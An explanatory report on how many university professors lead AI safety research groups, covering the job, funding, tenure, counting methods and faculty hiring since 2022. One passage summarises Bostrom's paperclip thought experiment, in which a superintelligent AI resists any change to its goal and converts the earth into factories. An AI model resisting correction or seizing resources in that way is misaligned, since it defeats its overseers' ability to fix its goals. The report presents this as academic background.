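# The supply of university professors who can lead AI safety research

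## What does a professor who leads an AI safety research group do?

A professor who leads an AI safety research group decides which problems the group works on, raises money, and supervises the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the daily work. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), robustness (keeping it working under unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), evaluation, and preventing misuse. The field developed largely outside universities, at non-profit organisations and AI companies, and few professors make it their main work.

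A professor who leads an AI safety research group produces research, in the form of papers, code and tests, and trains new researchers. A student who arrives knowing how to program should leave about five or six years later able to pick a problem and supervise someone else's work on it. Companies and non-profits also produce safety research, often faster and with far more computing power, but universities routinely train beginners to become independent researchers. The number of professors working on AI safety therefore affects how many people will be able to lead such research in ten years.

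### AI safety and alignment

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) limits technical AI safety research to work on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It sorts this work into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Its glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), includes the goals and values of society as a whole as well as those of the user. This matters because a system can do exactly what its user wants and still hurt a third party.

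*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is not part of safety, because meeting the builders' intent is what engineers call a system requirement, and a system can meet every such requirement and still be dangerous. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as preventing unintended harm and security as preventing deliberate attacks, but acknowledges that influential international reports use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. This broad definition fits what university groups work on, and it gives a higher count of AI safety professors than either narrow definition would.

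Two projects from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate the work. The first is in alignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward and the machine learns whatever behaviour earns the most of it, so a badly written reward produces the wrong behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that machines should instead work out what people value by watching how they act. He said in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster". One technique for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that people's actions seem to pursue.

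The other project concerns robustness. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2017 to 2023, showed that an AI agent can lose to an opponent that appears to move at random, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*. He called the opponent's behaviour an adversarial policy. The losing agent may have had the goal its designers wanted, but it failed because its training had left a weakness that an opponent could exploit.

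### A year in the job

The professor is the principal investigator (PI) on the group's grant applications. The US National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research, defines the PI in *Definitions of Categories of Personnel* (2023) as whoever is responsible for the scientific or technical direction of a project. The PI must also report to the funder. At a university, the PI is usually a professor. A skilled researcher in the group may write better code than the PI or know more about a given method, but the PI chooses the research questions and is accountable for the grant money.

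Raising that money takes up a good part of the year, even for well-known professors. In 2016 Russell was planning a new centre at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that went on to fund it, he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, spread over ten years. Most of this was already committed, or soon would be. He had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million and could expect to wait months for an answer. Grants then bring paperwork. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites estimates that a typical US academic researcher spends over 40 per cent of federally funded research time on administration. That figure covers all fields, and a group funded mainly by private grants may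 well have less paperwork.

Admissions also come at a fixed time each year. Hadfield-Menell asks prospective doctoral students to fill in a form instead of emailing him, because he cannot answer everybody fairly. He also typically does not meet applicants outside the formal process. Admitted students join a group that may also include postdocs, research engineers and administrative staff. NSF defines a postdoc as somebody with a doctorate in a temporary period of mentored advanced training, so the professor is supposed to teach postdocs too. The Berkeley centre has listed seven research fellows, five of them working with Russell.

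Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019) gives an average week of 54.8 hours for tenured and tenure-track professors at Iowa State University. They spent 21.6 hours on research, 13.3 on teaching, and 8.8 on mentoring student research, advising and developing courses, which left about 11 for everything else. The professors reported their own hours, the data are from 2018 and cover every subject, and professors in a computer science department with large grants may well teach less. If a professor divided all 8.8 hours among eight doctoral students, each would get about an hour a week, but developing courses takes some of that time. Some supervision also happens during research hours, when professor and student work on the same paper, but the total is still small.

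### The tenure track

Most of the people this report covers hold or want a tenure-track post, a probationary professorship that ends in a permanent job or in departure. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on the standard US rule in 1940. As AAUP's *Beginning a Faculty Appointment* explains, probation should last no more than seven years, with a decision by the end of the sixth. Seven years was a compromise, because three or four seemed too short to judge a scholar and ten would have alienated younger scholars. The AAUP favours a limit because a deadline forces colleagues to make a judgement they would rather put off, and because people who must ask every year whether they can stay are unlikely to write what they think. UT Austin's *Probationary Period* shows the same rule in force at a large public university.

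The offer letter should also state what the university will provide to start the group before outside grants arrive. A professor who started in autumn 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, should have a tenure decision by the summer of 2028. In the meantime, the new professor has to recruit students, win grants and publish work that established colleagues respect. Earning that respect was awkward for anyone whose colleagues thought AI safety eccentric. Colleagues also influence who is hired, since a search committee decides which applicants to interview. A department with no safety researcher must judge its first candidate without an expert of its own.

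In 2016, 73 per cent of US faculty members held part-time, fixed-term or other posts outside the tenure system, according to the AAUP. Some of them run research groups, but with less job security, and a doctoral student needs a supervisor who will still be there in five years.

### How the job differs at a company or a non-profit

Like a professor, a team lead at an AI company sets a direction and supervises people. The obvious differences are money and computing power. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and a dedicated team of engineers. Academic computer science "is not structured to support that", said Gleave, who founded and now runs the safety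 research organisation FAR.AI.

Professors have more freedom than company researchers to choose a question and publish the answer. One anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that researchers became unwilling to start work they might not get cleared. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this had since become harder. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine a company's speed with a professor's independence, but they depend on donors, and a small group of donors supplies much of the money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of many of these non-profits and of Transformer.

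The supervision differs as well. MATS Research, which runs a mentored training programme for new safety researchers, interviewed people across the field in late 2025 and found that the large AI companies separate the job of testing new safety ideas from the job of building them into products without making the products worse at anything else. A professor can prepare students for the first job but hardly at all for the second, because it requires access to the company's own systems. MATS has made supervision a separate occupation. Its advertisement for a *Research Manager* describes somebody who talks to trainees and their mentors, gives feedback on papers and makes sure each project has a workable plan. A professor does all of this in addition to choosing the research direction and finding the money.

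### How the subject entered universities

Much of the early thinking about alignment came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the first academics to take up the theme. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that even a goal this pointless is possible, because a machine's goals need not resemble human ones. Such a machine would judge any proposed change to its goal by the goal it already had, and would therefore resist the change. If it were also powerful enough, it would turn the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The choice of the first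 goal is therefore extremely important, since nobody may be able to correct it later. Bostrom limited the argument about resisting change to machines with one clearly identifiable top goal, which he doubted that humans have.

A computer science department could not do much with this argument until somebody turned it into problems for doctoral students. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in August 2016, was an early attempt to do so on a large scale. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years. The plan included seven other professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, and a list of technical topics that began with inverse reinforcement learning. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of machine learning and make it easier for researchers to move into the subject. It also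 said it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on these risks as Russell.

Most of the profession was unconvinced. In the week of the launch, the LA Times' *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) reported that experts saw machines overthrowing humanity "nowhere on the horizon". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

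After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the idea of very capable AI became much more ordinary, and computer science departments became more receptive to the subject. Saphra now describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. Senior professors have publicly supported it too. Of the fourteen people on the steering committee of the consensus that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, six are listed with a university affiliation, including Russell, and two more with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Sitting on a committee is a much smaller commitment than running a safety group.

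### Why the number of senior people matters

The shortage in AI safety research has shifted from students to supervisors. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs found plenty of junior researchers, with short research fellowships alone due to produce at least 2,000 people that year, but too few senior researchers to mentor them.

The best account of how mentoring limits the supply of senior researchers comes from MATS Research's 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, and extra money does not change that. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision. Many juniors then miss the supervised practice that would make them senior, which tends to prolong the shortage of senior researchers. A doctorate is one of the few arrangements that provide years of such practice to people who cannot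 yet work alone.

The interviewees also put little weight on ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted assessments from researchers already known in AI safety. If they are typical, a professor known in the field can get a student opportunities that an equally good professor outside it cannot. The interviewees expected that within two to five years AI tools would reduce the demand for junior technical work and increase the demand for people with research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. MATS was still looking for mentors in the autumn, and advertised for somebody to headhunt them in three to four cycles a year (*(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, 2026).

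A senior person can help others move into positions from which they can supervise researchers, and Russell's centre offers two examples. Karthika Mohan, a postdoc there from 2017 to 2021, became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, and Gleave founded FAR.AI. However, a centre tends to list its successes, and two people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The evidence for the shortage is weaker than you would expect from how often people repeat the claim. The April review is based on posts, documents and a handful of interviews and conversations. Many of its sources are old, and the latest good estimate of the field's size that its author could find was from 2023. It also relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, so the review and the MATS interviews are not independent evidence. MATS calls its own findings a synthesis of impressions,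 and because it trains newcomers, it has a stake in how people see the gap. It interviewed people from funders, think tanks, companies, non-profits and government bodies, but not universities, so its findings are about the employers who compete for senior researchers and provide very little evidence of how stretched the professors are.

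## How many professors lead AI safety research groups?

About 50 professors worldwide lead groups that work mainly on AI safety. Around 110 appear in public lists and surveys of the field, and perhaps 200 do enough safety research to belong on such a list. All three figures are rough because there is no official register and most academics who study AI safety also study something else. The total therefore depends on how much of a professor's work must be about safety for them to count.

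The people who make the lists also have different purposes. A student looking for a supervisor needs to know who can take on a doctoral student next autumn, and may not mind if half the group works on something else. A funder who wants more safety research cares much more about how much of the group's work is on safety. A university centre benefits from listing many affiliated professors, so it has little reason to remove any.

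### Two lists of names

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, keeps a list for people who want to do a PhD in AI safety. In November 2025 the list, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, had 58 names. It put 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, 7 under techniques for enhancing human feedback, 4 under machine learning security, 4 under measuring and forecasting risks, and 2 under multi-agent alignment, which concerns AI systems that deal with each other. The largest group, with 17 names, was "other / across areas", which suggests that these researchers are hard to classify.

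Each record gives a person's name, employer, area and a link to a profile, but not how much of their work is on safety. Famous departments are well represented, with five of the 58 people at Berkeley and four at Oxford. A professor with two students at a small university could easily be missing, especially a recent hire.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a list that professors apply to join, had 64 faculty members in November 2026. Of these, 28 had the title of assistant professor, so many probably did not have tenure yet. Members can get money for doctoral students and postdocs who study AI risks to humanity's survival, and applicants for the institute's fellowships use the list to find a mentor.

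Because professors apply, the list depends on which of them have heard of the institute, want its money and don't mind being associated with it. On the same page, the institute calls current frontier AI development unsafe and unaccountable, and some professors who do safety research may not want their names beside that statement. The list also includes people who are not professors with research groups in the usual sense. Michael Hippke is a lecturer at an observatory, Michele Neitz is a visiting professor at a law school, and Fazl Barez, who joined in autumn 2026, is a senior researcher at Oxford.

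The organisations that keep these lists add names but seldom remove them. All 34 professors on the Future of Life Institute page in April 2024 were still on it in November 2026. Both organisations list David Krueger at Cambridge, although he now works at the University of Montreal.

### Checking the 58 names

Counting everyone on the supervisor list gives 58. A stricter count includes only people who now hold a university post that lets them admit doctoral students. Three people on the list have employers that are not obviously universities. David McAllester qualifies because his employer, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, awards doctorates. Sheila McIlraith is listed under the Vector Institute but qualifies because she is a professor at the University of Toronto. Peter Clark does not qualify because his employer, the Allen Institute for AI, awards no degrees.

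Two others went to AI companies. Samuel Bowman joined Anthropic, and his alignment group at New York University closed in 2024. Anca Dragan went from Berkeley to Google DeepMind to lead its work on safety and alignment. A professor on leave keeps the title and may keep advising existing students, but is a poor choice for a new applicant. Without these three people, 55 remain. The 55 include Krueger, who changed countries when he moved to Montreal but can still supervise students.

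Even 55 is probably too high. Other people on the list may have moved without an obvious record, and in any year some professors who can admit students will be on sabbatical, short of money or already supervising as many students as they can manage.

The strictest rule counts a professor only if most of their recent papers are about safety. Applying it properly would mean reading and classifying perhaps the last ten papers from each group, and two careful readers would often disagree. For example, one might count a paper on how a language model stores facts as safety research because it could help detect a deceptive system, while the other might consider it just a paper about language models.

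A quicker check is whether the person is also listed as a safety researcher in a second source. Of the 55, 17 are also members of the Future of Life Institute community. Three others, David Bau at Northeastern University, Dawn Song at Berkeley and Jan Kulveit at Charles University in Prague, have groups listed in a 2025 headcount of the safety field. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the safety organisation LawZero, clearly belongs as well, which brings the total to 21.

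Much of the remaining disagreement is about interpretability. 80,000 Hours lists nine more researchers in that area, and a broad definition of safety would include them, raising the total to 30. The 25 people still left out include some who have long worked on other subjects. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan has worked for 25 years on computational markets and game theory, while Tom Griffiths at Princeton develops mathematical models of human cognition. A student interested in alignment might still learn a lot from either of them.

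| What a professor on the supervisor list must do to count | Number who pass |
|---|---|
| Appear on the list | 58 |
| Also hold a university post and be able to admit doctoral students | 55 |
| Also work mainly on safety | 21 to 30 |

The quicker check has its own bias, because a well-known professor is more likely to appear in a second source than an obscure one who works only on safety. Membership of a community also shows that a professor is interested in a subject, but not how much time they spend on it. Somebody who read all the papers might well arrive at a count outside the range of 21 to 30, though probably not near 55.

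### Estimating how many people both lists miss

The two lists contain 103 different names, 19 of which are on both. This overlap makes it possible to estimate how many people are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Call the lengths of the two lists n1 and n2, the number of names on both m, and the unknown total N. Then:

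N = n1 × n2 / m = 58 × 64 / 19 ≈ 195

Of the institute's 64 members, 19, or 30 per cent, are also on the 80,000 Hours list. If those 64 are a fair sample of all safety professors, then the 58 people on the 80,000 Hours list are about 30 per cent of the total, which would be roughly 195. Removing the obvious errors (Clark, Bowman, Dragan, Barez, Hippke and Neitz) lowers the estimate only slightly, to 55 × 59 / 17, or about 191.

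The formula works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. That is plainly false here, since anyone listing AI safety professors will think of Russell. Suppose there are really 200 safety professors, 40 famous and 160 obscure, and each list includes 60 per cent of the famous ones and 15 per cent of the rest. Each list will then have about 48 names, with about 18 on both, and the formula will give an estimate of 128. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of famous people, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

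The growth of the institute's list suggests that this has happened. Of its 34 professors in April 2024, 17 were also on the supervisor list, which gives an estimate of only 116. Of the 30 who joined later, only two were on the supervisor list. Applying the formula to those 30 alone gives 870, but this figure is unreliable because it depends on two people. The drop in overlap from half to one in fifteen is more informative. Well-known professors seem to have joined early, and the later members come from a much larger group that 80,000 Hours mostly missed. Some later members may also have become professors after 80,000 Hours drew up its list.

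The estimate also errs in the opposite direction, because both lists include people for whom safety is a side interest. The formula therefore estimates how many professors might plausibly get onto such a list, not how many work mainly on safety. If the 45 people who are only on the institute's list pass the strictest rule at the same rate as the 58 did (36 to 52 per cent), they add 16 to 23 professors. The two lists together would then contain roughly 37 to 53 professors who work mainly on safety.

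### Affiliated faculty

University centres have longer lists, but these are the least useful for counting. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has three faculty directors and 19 affiliated professors. Only seven of these 22 people have their main post in computer science. Others work in aeronautics, management science, infectious diseases or psychiatry, and one has retired. Four of the centre's graduate students work on positioning and navigation on the Moon. Much of its research is about preventing failures in aircraft, robots and vehicles, which is a different sense of "safety" from the one used in this report.

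The supervisor list includes three Stanford professors, Surya Ganguli, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Chelsea Finn, none of whom is affiliated with the centre. The Future of Life Institute lists one, Clark Barrett, a co-director of the centre. The count of Stanford safety professors is therefore one, three or 22, depending on the source.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists ten professors at four universities. Only the biographies of Russell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel mention AI safety or the long-term future of AI. Among the others, Emma Pierson works on inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang works on human behaviour and public health. The biography of Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist, lists her at Berkeley, with a move to Princeton planned for July 2018.

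Biographies can also make a professor look less involved than she is. Dragan's biography describes her research on how robots work with people but does not mention that she went on to lead safety research at a company. A count of affiliated professors shows only how many are willing to be associated with a centre, though affiliation can give a student a second adviser or a first collaborator.

### Full-time equivalents

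Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) accounts for part-time interest by weighting each person by the share of time they spend on the subject. Ten professors who each spend a tenth of their week on safety add up to one FTE. A 2025 estimate put technical AI safety research at about 600 FTEs, compared with about 300 in the same author's 2022 estimate. The author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and recent research, and then made an intuitive guess for each.

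Most of the 600 work outside universities. Thirteen professors have individual entries, averaging a little over seven FTEs each and ranging from 1 for Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville to 15 for Krueger, again at Cambridge. The estimate also includes 20 FTEs at the Stanford centre, 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 5 in Kulveit's group. Altogether, groups led by academics account for 131 FTEs, about a fifth of the field. That total includes students, postdocs and engineers, so it is not a count of professors.

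The estimate probably understates what universities do. It starts from organisations, so it includes professors only if they run a group that is recognisably about safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that a lot of academic safety work is done by groups that do not use the label, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The researcher also estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. The author accepted the main point, adding that someone who splits the week between ordinary model testing and new alignment methods, for example, would not be counted.

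Another reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for past years as well as for 2025, apparently because the author kept discovering groups that had existed for some time. The reader suggested that if this continued, the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The argument is weak because the author had also changed the method for past years, and the list included at least one error that made the total too high, an organisation counted twice. The academic part still looks the least complete, because most of its entries are well-known names.

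### Counting papers

Publication data avoid the problem of labels because they count papers regardless of what the researchers call themselves. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2 per cent of all AI research. Output roughly quadrupled over the period.

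Writing 45,000 AI safety papers in six years would require a lot of professors. If a typical group produced ten a year, it would take 750 groups. Ten is only an assumption, but even at twenty a year it would take 375. Companies write some of the papers, and Google produces more than any other organisation, but universities make up much of the rest of the top ten.

The difference comes mainly from ETO's definition, which ETO itself describes as very broad. Prominent topics in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, included gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a system learns from. Many people who write about these topics would not say they work on AI safety, and most of their groups would not suit a student who wanted to study alignment. ETO also acknowledges that the model makes mistakes. Growth in the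 number of papers is also a poor guide to growth in the number of professors, because established researchers can add a safety project without universities hiring anyone.

### Where the professors are

The table below shows the two lists by country, with Krueger in Canada.

| Country or region | Supervisor list | Future of Life community | On either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 36 | 62 |
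| United Kingdom | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Canada | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Australia | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Israel | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of the people are in the United States. Five of the twelve in Britain are at Oxford, and the Canadian group depends heavily on Toronto and Montreal. The British and Canadian numbers are small enough that one move changes them noticeably. When Krueger moved from Britain to Canada, the British count fell from 13 to 12 and the Canadian count rose from 10 to 11.

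The German figure seems too low. Neither of the two people listed in Germany has the title of professor. Hippke works at his observatory, and Vincent Fortuin leads a research group in Munich. Yet Germany ranks fourth in the world in ETO's publication counts, ahead of Canada, though this is partly due to ETO's broad definition. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* has also advertised doctoral positions in AI safety and alignment in Tübingen, a university town that is on neither list. Both lists come from organisations with roots in the English-speaking part of the field, and they seem to omit people who are not in contact with it.

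China is a much larger gap. It ranks second in ETO's counts, with authors on 12 per cent of the articles, even though ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese. The best count of Chinese groups comes from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in the country. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and some specialised systems with dangerous uses. It treated the last two or three people listed on each paper as senior authors, since the researchers who guide a project are usually listed last. It counted a group if at least one member was a senior author on three or more of the papers.

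Eleven groups passed. Most are at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and most are in Beijing or Shanghai. At least three are not at universities: a team at ByteDance, another at Microsoft Research Asia, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. That leaves at most eight university groups. Counting one professor for each would raise the number of professors who work mainly on safety from 37–53 to 45–61, hence the figure of about 50. Adding all eight is generous, since some may well do more research on other subjects than on safety.

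Concordia AI's rule is better than a list of names because anyone with the same papers can repeat it, and it drops people who stop publishing on the subject. Its previous count, in October 2023, included 13 groups. The new count removed five of those for publishing too little, added four others, and merged two Tsinghua entries because one professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work in both. Over the same period, the number of frontier safety papers rose from about six a month to nearly 15. The number of groups fell only because Concordia AI had made its criteria for inclusion stricter.

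The rule also has drawbacks. It excludes safety research on smaller models, which are often what a university can afford to study, and it does not count a new professor with two excellent papers. It is also far narrower than ETO's. Fifteen papers a month is about 180 a year, whereas ETO's figures imply an average of around 900 a year with Chinese authors. The two periods barely overlap, but most of the fivefold difference probably comes from the organisations' different definitions of safety.

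The Chinese figure is from 2024 and has probably risen since, even though ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) describes an underfunded doctoral track and only a handful of jobs nationwide. Shanghai AI Lab alone accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already had jobs at Tsinghua and other institutions, so adding it to a list of Chinese safety groups risks counting the same professors twice.

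## How have universities hired AI safety faculty since 2022?

Universities seem to have hired most of their new AI safety professors through ordinary computer science searches, for posts in areas such as machine learning, language processing and security. Few job advertisements mention AI safety, and those that do may use the term for other work, such as detecting bots on social media. Several US universities announced large AI hiring plans in 2026, but these plans do not set aside posts for AI safety. A safety researcher's chances of being hired therefore depend heavily on looking like a good candidate in a better-established field.

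### How a search works

In the US, hiring a professor usually takes about a year from the advertisement to the first day of work. Before advertising, the department decides which areas to hire in. Professors tend to argue for posts in their own areas, and the department also needs people to teach its courses. A department with no safety researcher and no safety course may have nobody to argue for a safety post.

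Hiring also depends on student numbers, which are falling. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, new computer science enrolments in the departments it follows from year to year fell by 12.9 per cent at bachelor's level and 15 per cent at doctoral level in 2025. A department that expects fewer students will probably get fewer new posts, and may well use them for subjects it already considers essential.

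The department then advertises, usually in the autumn. UW–Madison's *Assistant Professor of Computer Sciences* (2024) went online in late September with a deadline of 1 December, and described a plan to strengthen many areas of computing. An advertisement this broad helps safety candidates because they can't be rejected for working on the wrong subject, but it also makes them compete with candidates from every other area. A narrower advertisement can count against them. The University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor*, for posts starting from July 2026, particularly encourages applications in cybersecurity and computer systems, and also invites them in data science. An alignment researcher could still apply, but would have to be good enough to persuade the department to hire outside the areas it listed.

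Candidates have to describe themselves in terms that a hiring committee will recognise. In *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, Binghamton University asks applicants for a CV, statements on research, teaching and diversity, contact details for three references, and a cover letter with one sentence naming their main teaching and research areas. If a candidate writes "machine learning" in that sentence, the committee can tell which courses they could teach and which colleagues could judge their work, but it may not be able to tell either from "AI alignment".

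A candidate's publication list can be a bigger problem. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) requires recent AI papers in respected venues. In a 2023 online discussion, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that serious AI conferences and journals rarely accept a paper unless it shows that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon, though he admitted he had little data. If he was right, a candidate who attacks real models or studies their inner workings has an advantage over one who writes about systems that do not exist yet. Another commenter expected universities to prefer work on robustness and interpretability to work on alignment for its own sake.

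MATS found that ordinary academic references carry little weight at safety organisations. University committees may well give them more weight than references from safety organisations, because committee members know the leading machine learning professors but not the head of a small safety non-profit. Candidates who want to keep both options open need referees from academia and from safety organisations.

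Interviews can begin before the deadline. Johns Hopkins University's *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026* listed 1 December 2025 as the deadline for full consideration, but the department might start arranging interviews from 15 October and make offers that autumn. A safety researcher who waits until December could find some posts already filled. At the interview, candidates usually give a talk to people from across the department, including experts on databases or networks. This is probably the stage where safety candidates' prospects have improved most since 2022, because most of the audience has now used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes, so candidates can spend less of the talk explaining why safety research matters.

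The department then makes an offer, and the candidate may turn it down. In 2025, the departments covered by the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* tried to fill 388 assistant professor posts and filled 303 (78 per cent). When they failed to fill a post at any rank, the most common reason was that candidates had rejected their offers (46 per cent of the reasons given), compared with 21 per cent for finding nobody suitable. The association's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022* found a similar success rate, with 76 per cent of posts filled.

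A candidate whom several departments want can bargain over the start-up package and other terms. When a department's first choice declines, a safety researcher who was its second choice may get the offer, though some departments will prefer to leave the post empty and search again.

The new professor usually starts the following summer or autumn. The Binghamton post, for example, had a start date of 1 September 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when departments had already advertised most of the posts for 2023. So the first advertisements that could reflect it appeared in autumn 2023, for people who would start in 2024.

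Many candidates now on the market also chose their subject before the surge of interest in AI safety. The Computing Research Association recorded the previous positions of 218 new assistant professors in 2025. Of these, 38 per cent came from a recent postdoc, 34 per cent from another university and only 17 per cent straight from a doctorate. Karthika Mohan took the most common route, moving from a postdoc at Russell's centre to Oregon State. Someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT will finish in about 2028 or 2029, and may then spend a year or two as a postdoc. So most of the people departments have hired so far must have trained in something else first, or in safety when it was still a fringe subject.

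### What departments advertise for

The best evidence on advertised posts comes from Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute who has counted them every year for more than a decade. Wills (2023), *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, uses advertisements collected from four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2023. It includes only tenured and tenure-track posts in departments that teach computer science. The sample covers 423 institutions, 396 of them in the US.

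Wills divides each post equally among the topics the department names. If a department has one post and names four topics, each topic gets a quarter of a post. If it has three posts in security, security gets three. When a department writes "multiple positions" without giving a number, he counts four posts at a leading US university and three elsewhere. This gives 879 posts in total, although his summary says 865. He then sorts the topics into 16 areas.

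Artificial intelligence, including machine learning and data mining, came first with 21 per cent of posts, the highest share in the ten years of the study. Security came second with 18 per cent. The table below adds the year before, from Wills's 2022 edition, and figures for 2026 from Blackwell, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on a job site. Blackwell does not say who did the count, but his figures, including a 33 per cent fall in total posts since 2024, fit Wills's series. The last column is the number of posts multiplied by the AI share, assuming that posts with no stated area divide like the rest.

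| Posts starting in | Institutions | Posts | AI share | Security share | Implied AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | close to 1,000 | 18% | above 18% | about 180 |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | 18% | about 185 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 21% | about 171 |

AI's share of posts rose because departments cut posts in other areas. The number of AI posts has hardly changed, although Blackwell describes the rise as a surge in AI hiring. Safety researchers have about as many posts to apply for as they did in 2023, but they probably face more competition, because people in neighbouring fields have good reason to describe their work as AI.

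Wills's list of topics for 2024 includes neither "AI safety" nor "alignment". The closest entries are "Responsible AI", "Explainable AI" and a combined entry for AI ethics, fairness and explainability. Wills may have put an occasional mention of safety under one of these, but his list is detailed enough to include music, atmospheric science and the metaverse, so he would probably have listed AI safety if more than a handful of departments had asked for it.

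This is good evidence that safety professors who started in 2024 were hired for posts that named other topics or no topic. Departments named no preferred topic for 239 of the 879 posts, about 27 per cent, and a safety researcher could have taken any of those. The categories in 80,000 Hours' list of supervisors also fit this explanation, since the interpretability researchers on the list could apply for posts in machine learning or language processing, and the machine learning security specialists for posts in security.

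Wills counts searches, but a department may hire someone quite different from the person it advertised for. He also leaves out departments of engineering, information science and data science unless they house computer science, so he would miss a safety post in any of those he excludes. Stronger evidence would come from tracing each new safety professor back to the advertisement they answered and asking the department what it expected them to work on.

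### Advertisements that mention safety

Departments have advertised AI safety posts since 2022, but they use the term loosely. Binghamton's advertisement lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among its areas of interest, and explains it as adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection, and robust and secure systems. Work on adversarial AI and robustness would count as safety research under this report's definition, but bot detection is mostly about how people misuse social media. The advertisement's other areas include hate speech, misinformation, bias and the use of machine learning to moderate online posts.

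The university's existing research helps explain the mixture. In 2025 Binghamton set up an Institute for AI and Society with money from New York state. The institute's director, Jeremy Blackburn, studies antisemitism online, according to *BU to establish 'Institute for AI and Society'*, an article in the student newspaper Pipe Dream. A department that already works on online harm is likely to interpret "AI safety" in terms of that work. An alignment researcher could apply, but somebody who studies extremist forums might fit the advertisement better.

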